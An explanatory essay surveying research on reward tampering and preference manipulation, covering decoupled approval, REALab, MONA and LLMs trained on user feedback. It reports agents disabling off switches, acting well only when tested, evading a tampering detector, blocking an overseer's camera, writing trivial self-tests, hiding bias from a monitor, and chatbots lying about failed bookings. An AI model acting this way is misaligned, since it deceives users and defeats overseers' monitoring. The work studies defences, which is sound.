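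An agent that maximizes the rewards it will actually receive has good reason to type the command. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that if an agent can fix all its future rewards at a set value, doing so beats every course of action without tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even the prospect of tampering later would give a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people, who might shut it down if they found out.

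According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem. In 2003 he proposed *Gödel machines*, agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. His solution was for the agent to simulate possible futures and rate them all by the reward function it has at the time. Let S_t be the state at step t, Θ_t the reward function in force at that step, and m the last step. At step k, a standard agent maximizes the expected value of

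Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Θ_t),

while Schmidhuber's agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Θ_k).

The chess agent then gains nothing from the command, because a future in which it stops playing scores badly under its present reward function, however high the new function would score it.

The second sum still does not specify how the agent expects to act later. At step k+1, the agent will choose its action using Θ_{k+1}, which may differ from Θ_k. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes this into account, as a sophisticated planner does. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if Θ_k will govern all its later actions, as a naive planner does.

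### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues show the difference in a small grid world, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each Θ is either +1 or −1. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent starts with the wrong function, which gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip either number itself by stepping on a tile.

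Suppose the agent can get two rocks and one diamond into the goal area. A standard agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects all three objects, earning 3 points per step once they are in place.

A TI-considering agent foresees that after a correction it would gather the diamond and leave the rocks. Its present reward function assigns −1 per step to that outcome and 2 to gathering two rocks, so the agent avoids the user, leaves the tiles alone and gathers rocks.

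A TI-ignoring agent expects to keep gathering rocks whatever happens to its reward function, so it predicts 2 points per step whether or not it passes the user. With no reason to make a detour, it passes the user, who corrects its reward function, and from then on it gathers diamonds.

| Agent | Scores later steps by | Expects its later actions to serve | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
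| Standard | The function in force at each step | The function in force at each step | Changes its function and gathers both |
| TI-considering | Today's function | The function in force at each step | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Today's function | Today's function | Accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |

The TI-ignoring agent does what the designer wants partly because of where the user is standing. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks. If one of the tiles lay on its shortest route, the agent would have no reason to step around it.

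### The causal paths and the assumptions behind them

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out when such results hold in general. They look for paths from an agent's action through its reward function to its reward. A standard agent has such a path because today's action can change tomorrow's reward function, which determines tomorrow's reward. Scoring everything by today's reward function removes that path.

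A TI-considering agent still has a longer path. Today's action can change tomorrow's reward function, which determines tomorrow's action, which affects a later state, and today's function scores that state. A TI-ignoring agent leaves out the link from tomorrow's function to tomorrow's action, because it plans as if tomorrow's action will serve today's function.

There could be other paths, and three assumptions rule them out:

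- The reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
- It is *uninformative*, meaning that it tells the agent nothing extra about how the world will develop.
- It is *state-based*, meaning that it scores states of the world and does not care which reward function will be in force later.

According to Claim 2 in the paper, if all three hold, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. This is a weak sense of "preserve", in which the function may change as long as whatever is best under the new function is also best under the old one.

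Under Claim 3, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason at all to influence its reward function if the function is private and state-based. The function does not have to be uninformative, because the agent also plans as if it will never see any later function.

Which agent is better depends on what the designer fears. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues worried mainly about agents that damage their own goals. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function, which favours the TI-considering agent. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Letting the user change it matters more for Alice's assistant than it does when the reward function belongs to a machine, because here the change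 is Alice changing her mind.

### Which learning algorithms behave in which way

When developers train an agent by trial and error, their choice of algorithm can determine whether it foresees such changes, even if they never decide whether it should. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a closely related problem, in which something overrides the agent's actions, as when a supervisor interrupts a robot.

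The algorithms differ in how they estimate what an action is worth. All but the last of the following add the immediate reward to an estimate of what comes next:

- *Q-learning* assumes that the agent will take the best available next action, even if a supervisor would prevent it. It therefore learns as if nobody ever intervened.
- *Virtual Sarsa* uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, before any override. It also ends up ignoring interventions.
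- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that really occurred, so it takes future interventions into account.
- *Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most. They take account of every intervention that affects the total.

In one test, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disabled its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable the switch, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small immediate reward, after which many of its moves were random. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mistakenly drank it because they ignored interventions, which had been an advantage with the off switch.

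In a third test, a supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and stopped the real task if the agent exploited a flaw there. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor caught them every time. Empirical Sarsa learned to work in the simulation, where nobody would stop it. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the agents that got caught may be preferable, even though they earned less, because they made the flaw obvious.

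Earlier researchers had thought that whether an algorithm ignores interventions depends on whether it is *off-policy*, like Q-learning, and learns the value of a policy other than the one it is following, or *on-policy*, and learns the value of the policy it is following. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores interventions.

Based on this work and earlier work on interruptions, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. An assistant trained by Q-learning can still have an incentive to influence people, because Q-learning ignores only what overrides its actions and learns about anything that appears as a change of state. Langlois and Everitt point out that a Q-learning agent would avoid the whisky if the designer treated drunkenness as part of how the world responds.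 A recommender's designer does something similar by putting the user's tastes in the state. If the reward is the user's latest click, Q-learning can then learn which recommendations produce tastes that lead to more clicks, and it will maximize the real-time total. To get a TI-ignoring assistant, the designer also has to score each plan by a single set of preferences.

### An assistant that foresees Alice's change of mind

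Carroll and colleagues describe what amounts to present-preference planning and call it "essentially identical" to the TI-ignoring design, with a person's θ_k in place of the machine's Θ_k.

A machine can apply its current reward function to any number of imagined futures, but Alice cannot practically rate thousands of them. The assistant therefore needs a model of how she would rate them, and any mistakes in that model will affect its plans.

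A TI-considering assistant would use the same scores but also predict its own later behaviour. On Monday, when Alice wants to eat well, it can predict that it will order fast food on Friday if she changes her mind by then. That order scores badly under Monday's preferences, so the assistant has a reason to keep her preferences as they are. It would have no reason to prevent her from developing a new taste in music, as long as this made no difference to what it should do later.

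Alice would probably welcome an assistant that shields her from fast-food advertising. But it would have the same reason to keep her from her doctor, or from a friend with a good argument. Under Claim 2, the assistant would have an incentive to preserve her preferences, but the claim doesn't limit how it might do so.

This seems to favour the TI-ignoring design, as in the grid world. But all three assumptions are doubtful for people, and Claim 3 depends on two of them.

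### People act on their preferences

A reward function inside a machine does nothing by itself. Alice's preferences are not private, because they affect how she shops, cooks and makes appointments whether or not the assistant is involved. The assistant can therefore affect a later state by changing Alice's preferences, which changes what she does. Her present preferences score that state, and the TI-ignoring design doesn't remove this path.

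In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can raise his target to three or four units by making him more anxious about dehydration. Drinking two units is best by his present preferences, so the assistant convinces him that he needs three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but his rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5 because he is anxious and still below his target. If the assistant plans again by his new preferences, the same reasoning favours raising the target to four.

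In this case the assistant changes Charlie's preferences to satisfy the ones he has now. The same path can give an assistant a reason to keep preferences fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' version of the cooking game Overcooked, suppose the person at first enjoys only delivering plates of soup. They wander over to the onions and could easily carry one back to the pot, which would help the team's score. But delivering it would move their preferences halfway towards onions, so they would want to spend less time on plates. A robot that scores everything by their initial preferences has an incentive to stop them from delivering the onion.

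The incentive comes from what the person will do, so it remains even if the robot ignores changes in its own future behaviour. The example with content of varying strength shows this. Suppose the assistant chooses the first serving, a₁, and the person chooses the second. By then their taste is a₁, so they pick what suits them best, a₁ + 0.5. A sophisticated assistant choosing both servings had to plan for the same second serving, so the best first serving by the starting taste is again 0.25. A TI-ignoring assistant would serve 0.5 first if it chose both, but here it also serves only 0.25, because a stronger first serving would change what the person chooses next.

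A designer could block this path by having the assistant predict people's behaviour as if their preferences will never change. But the assistant would then base its plans on predictions that may be wrong. For example, it might fill the freezer with vegetables for someone who is about to start ordering burgers every night.

### Preferences carry information, and people care about them

If Alice suddenly stops wanting the fish at a café, there may be something wrong with the fish. The assistant could then learn something about the world from her preferences that it might not learn any other way. This is bound to happen often if preference states are defined broadly to include beliefs, because people's beliefs respond to evidence.

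Everitt and colleagues warn that a TI-considering agent may then have an incentive to modify the reward function, because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. Alice's assistant might show her an alarming article about the café just to see whether she knows more about it.

A TI-ignoring assistant has no such reason, because it plans as if it will never see Alice's later preferences. So it also doesn't plan for the possibility that they will change. Even if there is a good chance that she will want something else by the weekend, it buys food only for what she wants today and assigns no value to waiting to find out.

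The third assumption is that preferences are only about states of the world, but people also care about what they will want later. Parfit's Russian nobleman dreads losing his ideals, and many smokers would like to be rid of their craving. When someone's present preferences are partly about their future ones, the assistant's action can directly affect today's score by changing those later preferences. Both kinds of assistant then have a reason to influence the person. The nobleman's assistant would try to keep his preferences as they are, and the smoker's would try to change them. The DR-MDP satisfies the assumption only because it has no direct way to represent such wishes.

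It would be odd to call it tampering when an assistant helps someone stop craving cigarettes at their request. The word fits machines better, because a designer can usually say which changes to a reward function are legitimate. But a score based only on whether the nobleman stays a socialist gives his assistant the same credit for reminding him of his reasons every year as for making sure he never hears the other side. If he cares how the assistant does it, the score has to reflect that too.

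### Influence without a reason for it

Even if the assumptions hold and a TI-ignoring assistant has no reason to influence anyone, it can still change people as a side effect. Claim 3 doesn't cover such effects, which Everitt and colleagues leave for future work.

Carroll and colleagues work out, for several of their examples, what happens when an assistant scores plans by a person's present preferences and replans as those preferences change. In one example, Derek wants to be a poet but would come to dislike the life. While he still has that ambition, the assistant encourages him, because it scores his whole future by his current wish to write. Once he is an unhappy poet, it replans and stops encouraging him.

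A recommender of this kind also serves clickbait to any user who still trusts it, no matter how far ahead it plans. It can predict that the user will become disillusioned, but it scores every later step as if the user still liked clickbait. Once the user is disillusioned, it switches to news.

In both examples, the harm shows up only in the scores of the person who has changed. Disregarding those scores removes the assistant's incentive to change people, but also one incentive to avoid such harm.

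### A working version

For years, discussion of current-reward-function optimization was mostly theoretical. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, write that none of the earlier work they cite had tested it in practice, and they build a version for standard learning algorithms. Their agent treats each new experience as something that might change its values for the worse:

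1. It compares the reward it has just received with the reward it predicted. If the two are close, it learns from the experience as usual.
2. If they differ, it simulates some further training twice, once with the new experience and once without it.
3. It scores the two resulting policies by its current estimate of long-term reward.
4. If learning from the experience would lead to a lower score, it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

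Opryshko and colleagues tested this on a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, although the designer still wants diamonds. They also used three other grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. Ordinary learning algorithms exploited the false rewards. Agents trained with the new method performed about as well at the intended tasks as agents trained directly on the true reward. The method needs some initial data without tampering, because the agent otherwise can't tell a false reward from real progress. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected these data in versions where tampering was impossible.

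The design is closer to TI-considering than to TI-ignoring, because the agent predicts how learning will change its later behaviour and judges the result by its present values. This suits a faulty switch, but it could go badly wrong with a person. Suppose Alice's assistant has learned that she wants vegetables, and on Friday she gives a burger the top rating. The rating is far from what the assistant predicted, so it runs the check. If it learned from the rating, it would order more burgers, which score badly under its current estimate of her preferences. It therefore discards the rating, as it would a reading from a broken sensor, even if Alice has sincerely changed her mind.

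The method's theoretical guarantee is that if the agent's estimates are always within ε of the intended reward, the agent never accepts an experience that would make its true performance worse by more than 2ε. This doesn't help once Alice has changed her mind, because the guarantee assumes a fixed intended reward and it is unclear whether that should be Monday's or Friday's.

The check could also miss gradual changes. The agent runs it only when a reward differs enough from its prediction, and it updates its predictions as it learns. If Alice's taste shifted a little with every meal, each rating might be close enough to the prediction not to trigger the check, and the assistant would end up accepting the whole shift. It could therefore resist a change of mind caused by one conversation with her doctor but accept an equally large one caused by the meals it served.

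## Decoupled approval and its limits when tastes shift

Current-reward-function optimization changes how an agent plans. A developer can also change how the agent learns from the people who rate it, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues do in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They start from an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to raise the ratings. It may learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings, or whose wishes are easy to meet. The problem is how to make an assistant follow the user's current preferences without giving it an incentive to change them.

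The proposed solution is decoupled approval. The user judges possible actions instead of reporting satisfaction, and the assistant chooses the action it asks about independently of the one it takes.

### Approval that already looks ahead

Uesato and colleagues use *approval* to mean a judgement of how good it would be for the agent to take a particular action, including all its consequences. They write δ(s, a) for the approval of action a in state s, so δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂) if the user would rather the agent took a₁ than a₂. When Alice is trying to eat better, a burger might satisfy her tonight but still get low approval, because she is also thinking of next month.

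Since approval already includes the long-term consequences, the agent can use single-step scoring and pick the action with the highest approval at each step. Adding up approvals over many steps would count the same consequences several times. It would also give the agent a reason to seek out situations in which the user approves more easily, which is the problem with the real-time total. However, the user now has to look ahead. Uesato and colleagues assume that users know their world well enough to do this accurately, so that the most approved action at each step is also best in the long run.

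An action can still affect its own rating. If the assistant flatters Alice and she rates the flattery while it has her in a good mood, the assistant learns to flatter her, even if she would have disapproved beforehand. Alice could avoid this by rating each action before the assistant takes it, but Uesato and colleagues consider that impractical because the assistant would have to wait for her at every step.

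Decoupled approval is meant to give similar protection without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the user about the other (the *query*), and learns only from the answer. Flattery may still put Alice in a good mood, but having just flattered her no longer makes the assistant more likely to ask about flattery.

### Why an equal lift in every rating cancels out

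Uesato and colleagues give two versions of the method. The simpler one uses policy gradients, a family of algorithms that store the policy as a set of adjustable numbers, w, and nudge them after each piece of feedback:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a and a query k independently from its policy π_w.
2. It takes action a, and the world moves to a new state s′.
3. It receives a rating d of the query, which the new state may have distorted.
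4. It changes w by α d ∇ log π_w(k | s), where α is a small step size.

Changing w in the direction ∇ log π_w(k | s) makes k more likely. A high rating moves the policy further in that direction. If the agent always asked about the action it had just taken, so that k = a, this would be the ordinary algorithm.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about the distortion. The rating must have the form

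d = δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where the offset c(s′) may depend on where the action has led but not on what the agent asks about. A good mood that adds two points to everything Alice rates has this form. Proposition 7 in the paper says that the average update is then exactly what it would be without any distortion. To prove it, we split the average update in two:

E[ d ∇ log π_w(k | s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) ∇ log π_w(k | s) ] + E[ c(s′) ∇ log π_w(k | s) ].

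The first term on the right is the undistorted update. In the other term, s′ depends on the action but not on the query, and the agent drew the two independently. The expectation is therefore a product, E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π_w(k | s)], and its second factor is zero:

Σ_k π_w(k | s) ∇ log π_w(k | s) = Σ_k ∇ π_w(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the queries add up to 1 for any w, so they cannot all rise together, and an equal push on every query has no effect on average. If the query is the action itself, the expectation does not split. The extra term is then the gradient of the average offset, so training teaches the agent to make the offset larger.

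An example in the paper's appendix has two actions, which we can think of as helping Alice cook, with an approval of 1, and flattering her, with an approval of 0. Flattery also adds 10 to the next rating. An assistant that asks about its own last action sees ratings of 1 for cooking and 10 for flattery, so it learns to flatter. Suppose a decoupled assistant flatters her half the time. This adds an average of 5 points to every rating, so cooking gets 6 and flattery gets 5. Cooking stays 1 point ahead however often the assistant flatters her. Uesato and colleagues ran this 100 times from random starting points. With decoupling, the policy-gradient agent favoured the right action at more than 80% of steps in 95 runs. Without decoupling, no run reached that level.

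The result is about averages. Each single update still contains the offset, so large swings in mood would make training noisier.

The other version adapts Q-learning, for which drawing the query separately isn't enough. As the policy changes during training, the agent goes through periods of often flattering Alice and often asking about flattery. High ratings then coincide with queries about flattery, even though neither causes the other. Giving more weight to answers to rarely asked queries corrects for this. Q-learning mostly favoured the right action in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, and in 15 without it.

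### Tests in a world where the agent can reach its own feedback

In most simulations, the agent can't tamper with the channel that delivers its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world where it can. Feedback passes through *registers*, which are pairs of blocks in the same space as the agent. The distance between the blocks encodes the rating. Moving one block falsifies the next rating, and moving the other falsifies every rating from then on.

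In the main task, Uesato and colleagues had agents collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 points lay behind a door that the agent could open by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to gather the small ones first. The approval came from a neural network that had been trained on a version of the task with secure rewards and was not designed to detect or penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the rating the agent read ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

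| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Imitation of a demonstrator, with secure feedback | 8% | 14.0 |
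| Reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough measure of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. With decoupled policy gradients, the rate fell to the same level. The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

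Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came with the switch to approval and one-step learning, before any decoupling. Agents trained this way didn't look for registers, but they threw or carried one if they came across it while collecting apples. How much decoupling adds will therefore depend on how often the task brings the agent close to its source of feedback, which is nearly always for an assistant that talks with its user all day. Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that accidental tampering is harder to avoid when a task involves talking to the supervisor than when it involves moving objects.

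The results are averages over two training runs per agent, and most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is far more feedback than people could give. Decoupled queries would also be harder for real people to judge than for the network, because people would have to imagine the results of actions that nobody took. The theory assumes accurate approval and doesn't cover how a neural network generalizes to new situations. They also think the assumption of an equal offset is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the ratings of queries about those same actions.

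### When an action changes the order of the ratings

Changing somebody's taste is often self-aggrandizing in this sense. A good mood raises Alice's ratings of both vegetables and burgers, but a new taste for burgers raises her burger ratings and may lower her vegetable ratings. Kumar and colleagues argue that a corrupted register can represent a lasting change in a person's preferences as well as a false report, because the agent only sees the rating that arrives. The agent does see only the rating, but in the experiments, pushing a block changes that rating by roughly the same amount whatever the agent asked about, and the network that rated the apple collectors used a fixed standard. The experiments are therefore evidence about something like changes in mood, and much weaker evidence about changes in taste.

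The following calculations apply the method to the examples used so far. Suppose the app draws an action and a query for the original Bob, and he answers after the action has had its effect. If the app has done nothing, he gives −100 to a conspiracy video and 10 to no video. If it has shown him one, he is now a believer and gives 100 and −100. Let p be the probability that the app's policy shows the video. The average ratings are

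- for a showing: −100(1 − p) + 100p = 200p − 100,
- for no showing: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

Showing the video gets the higher average when p is more than 110/310, or about 35%. An app that starts by showing it half the time will learn to show it always, while one that starts at 10% will learn never to show it. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that weaker guarantees might hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. Decoupling helps here, since an app that asked about its own last action would get 100 for showing the video and 10 for not showing it, and would learn to convert Bob whatever its starting rate. But decoupling protects Bob only if the app showed the video less than about 35% of the time before training.

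Rarity can't help in the example with content of varying strength, because every serving changes the person's taste. Suppose the person starts at taste 0 and the assistant serves strength a. Their taste is now a, so they rate a query of strength k at k − (k − a)². Before the serving they would have rated it at k − k². The difference is

2ak − a².

The second part, −a², is the same for every query, so it cancels, as in Proposition 7. The first part, 2ak, grows with k, so whenever the assistant serves something strong, the person's ratings of strong content rise more than their ratings of mild content.

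If the policy's servings have mean μ and variance σ², the average rating of query k is

k − (k − μ)² − σ²,

which is highest at k = μ + 0.5. The person's original taste doesn't appear in this formula at all. By that taste, the best serving is 0.5. But once the policy is centred on 0.5, the best query appears to be 1, and once it is centred on 1, the best appears to be 1.5. Training has no point at which to stop.

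This drift is worse than the drift from single-step scoring because the policy drifts as well as the person. Suppose the assistant trains on thousands of people who each start at taste 0 and receive only one serving. Each person's taste moves at most once, but each new person gets a stronger serving than the people before them.

Decoupling doesn't change the average update in this case. Suppose the policy draws its servings from a bell curve with a fixed spread, so training changes only the mean, μ. If the person rates servings by their original taste, the average update to the mean is α(1 − 2μ), which reaches zero at the right answer, 0.5. If they give decoupled ratings after the serving, the average update is α, however high the mean already is. It is also α if the assistant asks about the serving itself, because the person's new taste matches the serving exactly and they rate it at a.

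An assistant has to learn from the ratings it gets, and it cannot tell a corrupted rating from a sincere change of mind. One could argue that the person was supposed to give approval as it stood before the action, and that any other rating is corrupted. Kumar and colleagues similarly define the true reward for a personal assistant by the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. But that definition only specifies what the ratings ought to measure, and doesn't help the assistant identify which ratings are corrupted.

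### Asking before acting

If the person rates the query before the assistant serves anything, the current serving can't distort the rating. Someone at taste 0 then correctly gets 0.5, and Bob says no when asked before the first video.

Asking in advance prevents an action from influencing its own rating. But earlier ratings and servings can still influence the person, so the step-by-step drift remains.

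Taste drifts all the way to strength 10 after twenty servings when people rate only the serving in front of them. But approval is supposed to include what follows. If the person knows that twenty servings are coming, they could foresee at every step how each remaining serving will change their taste and what the assistant will serve as a result, and judge it all by their taste at that step. The most approved servings would then be those of the sophisticated planner, which end at a strength of about 1.8. To do this, the person has to predict their own changes of taste, which people trying something new often can't do. They also have to judge those changes by the taste they have now instead of the one they expect to have.

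### MONA

A more recent method keeps the far-sighted approval and the short-sighted learning but drops the separate query. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", have the agent choose the action with the highest

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).

Here r^I is the immediate reward from the environment, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through several undesired steps that would not have earned it separately. An early step in such a plan gets no credit for the later reward, so training favours it only if the step itself looks good to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer doesn't recognize the plan.

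In their Theorem 3.1, Farquhar and colleagues express this using the causal diagrams used to analyse single-step scoring. A MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state and the present rewards, but not later ones. It can still gain by making its present action look better than it is. They state that MONA can't cure sycophancy, where a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, because a chatbot can do this in a single reply.

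They tested the method in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which it had to get past its own tests. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but its instructions did not mention how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times with a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate tests that it had not written.
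- **Judging loans.** The same model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without nationality was 0.4. The MONA model reached about that score. The ordinary one exceeded it, because it had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for the other. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing in either case.
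- **Pushing boxes.** In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would see the box and end the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. MONA agents pushed in one.

In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers estimated how useful a summary was by passing it to a fixed copy of the model and using the resulting decision as the approval. Hacking returned, even though the agent still learned one step at a time. It learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed model. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. Ratings collected after an assistant's advice has had an effect are therefore a poor source of approval, much as in the content example.

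Approval based on forecasts can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an ideal planner would go on to collect, MONA produces the ideal planner's policy. Suppose the reward is Bob's rating at each of three steps, and an overseer approves actions by accurately forecasting his later ratings. Converting Bob brings the higher total rating, so the overseer approves it, and even a completely short-sighted agent will do it. A far-sighted overseer therefore also has to judge the future by preferences that the agent has not produced.

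In an interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, Filan (2025) described how this could happen without anybody planning it. An AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer foresees that he will give it a thumbs-up later, so he gives one now. The AI then has a reason to make the next chemical a little stronger. Lindner said he had no argument against this within the story, and that the later reward was leaking into the approval. Filan suggested that an overseer is at risk only if he foresees the high rating but not why it would be a bad sign. Lindner thought this would be uncommon. With tastes it may be quite common, because someone who expects to enjoy a thing later often takes that as a reason to try it.

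Lindner also qualified the coding result. The model that rated the tests was instructed to judge only correctness, but it probably gave thorough tests higher ratings, and he thought this was likely the main reason the MONA model didn't write trivial ones. The researchers never tried a rater that judged only correctness. MONA removes the reward for setting up a hack, but something still has to make the honest action more attractive, and here that was probably the higher ratings for thorough tests.

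### What happens when the overseer has to be learned

In the grid world, the approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, sometimes with random noise added. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined a less ideal overseer. He first checked the data the original researchers had released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. For MONA with perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

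Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push a box into the hole has little chance to hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might make these agents competent or teach them to hack.

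Heath suggests trying MONA next on recommender systems, which can raise clicks by gradually shifting what people like. MONA should help when the shift begins with recommendations people dislike, because it stops rewarding the system for the clicks that come later. It doesn't prevent step-by-step drift, because people approve of each recommendation right away.

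## What systems trained on momentary user feedback have done

Whether real systems behave like the assistants in these examples depends on how developers train them and how people respond. Three behaviors are easily confused. A chatbot may flatter Alice without changing what she wants. It may change what she wants without gaining anything from the change, as a single-step assistant does when each serving is slightly stronger than the last. Or it may have learned to change what she wants because doing so raises its later scores, as with the app that converts Bob. Flattery is well documented, including in deployed systems. Some experiments find modest changes in what people want after weeks of use. But the evidence that systems learn to cause such changes to raise later scores comes from simulations.

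### How closely training matches the formulas

Carroll and colleagues identify which objective each common training method most resembles. Recommenders that learn by trial and error to collect clicks come close to the real-time total. Most deployed recommenders instead pick each item for its own predicted engagement, which resembles single-step scoring unless the prediction covers a longer period and the developers keep retraining on the results.

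Developers usually train chatbots through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare or rate replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. They generally optimize one reply at a time, which is close to single-step scoring if a step is a whole reply. If a step is instead each small piece of text that the chatbot adds, the method is closer to scoring by final preferences, because people judge a reply after reading all of it. Scoring by the real-time total would require users to rate every reply and developers to maximize the sum over the conversation. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a possible variant that is not known to be common.

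None of these matches is exact. Paid annotators often rate replies in conversations they took no part in, so any incentive is to influence the annotators. User ratings are closer to the formulas, but users rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their mood or opinion. Developers also pool ratings from many users. Carroll and colleagues' comparison assumes that the system can tell what state a person is in, that everyone's preferences change in the same way, and that training covers enough kinds of people. If these assumptions fail, the reward model learns a mixture of many people's preferences at different times. Carroll and colleagues therefore regard their matches as favourable interpretations of current methods.

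### Flattery

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users affects a language model. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the paper's settings. In each of several rounds, the model talked with simulated users, another language model rated the replies as those users would, and training made highly rated replies more likely.

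In one setting, users discussed a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and gave good ratings if the chatbot supported what they wanted to do. In another, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. Within a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage drug use, theft and violence, and to agree with even the most extreme political views. In a third, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this kind of training.

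At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a problem. Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with most users giving sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the result held with different hints. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would hardly notice the problem.

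The safeguards the researchers tried did not reliably prevent the harmful behaviour. One safeguard, mixing in standard safety training data, did little to reduce it even when that data made up as much as 75% of the total, though it did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour. Models trained with every user rewarding harm often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users rewarded it, the scores did not differ at all.

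Another safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to check each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. When users sought help or asked political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned instead to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all, which is harder to detect.

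The simulated users rewarded bad replies because the researchers had designed them to. The experiments therefore show that a system trained on user feedback will learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but they don't measure how common such users are among real people.

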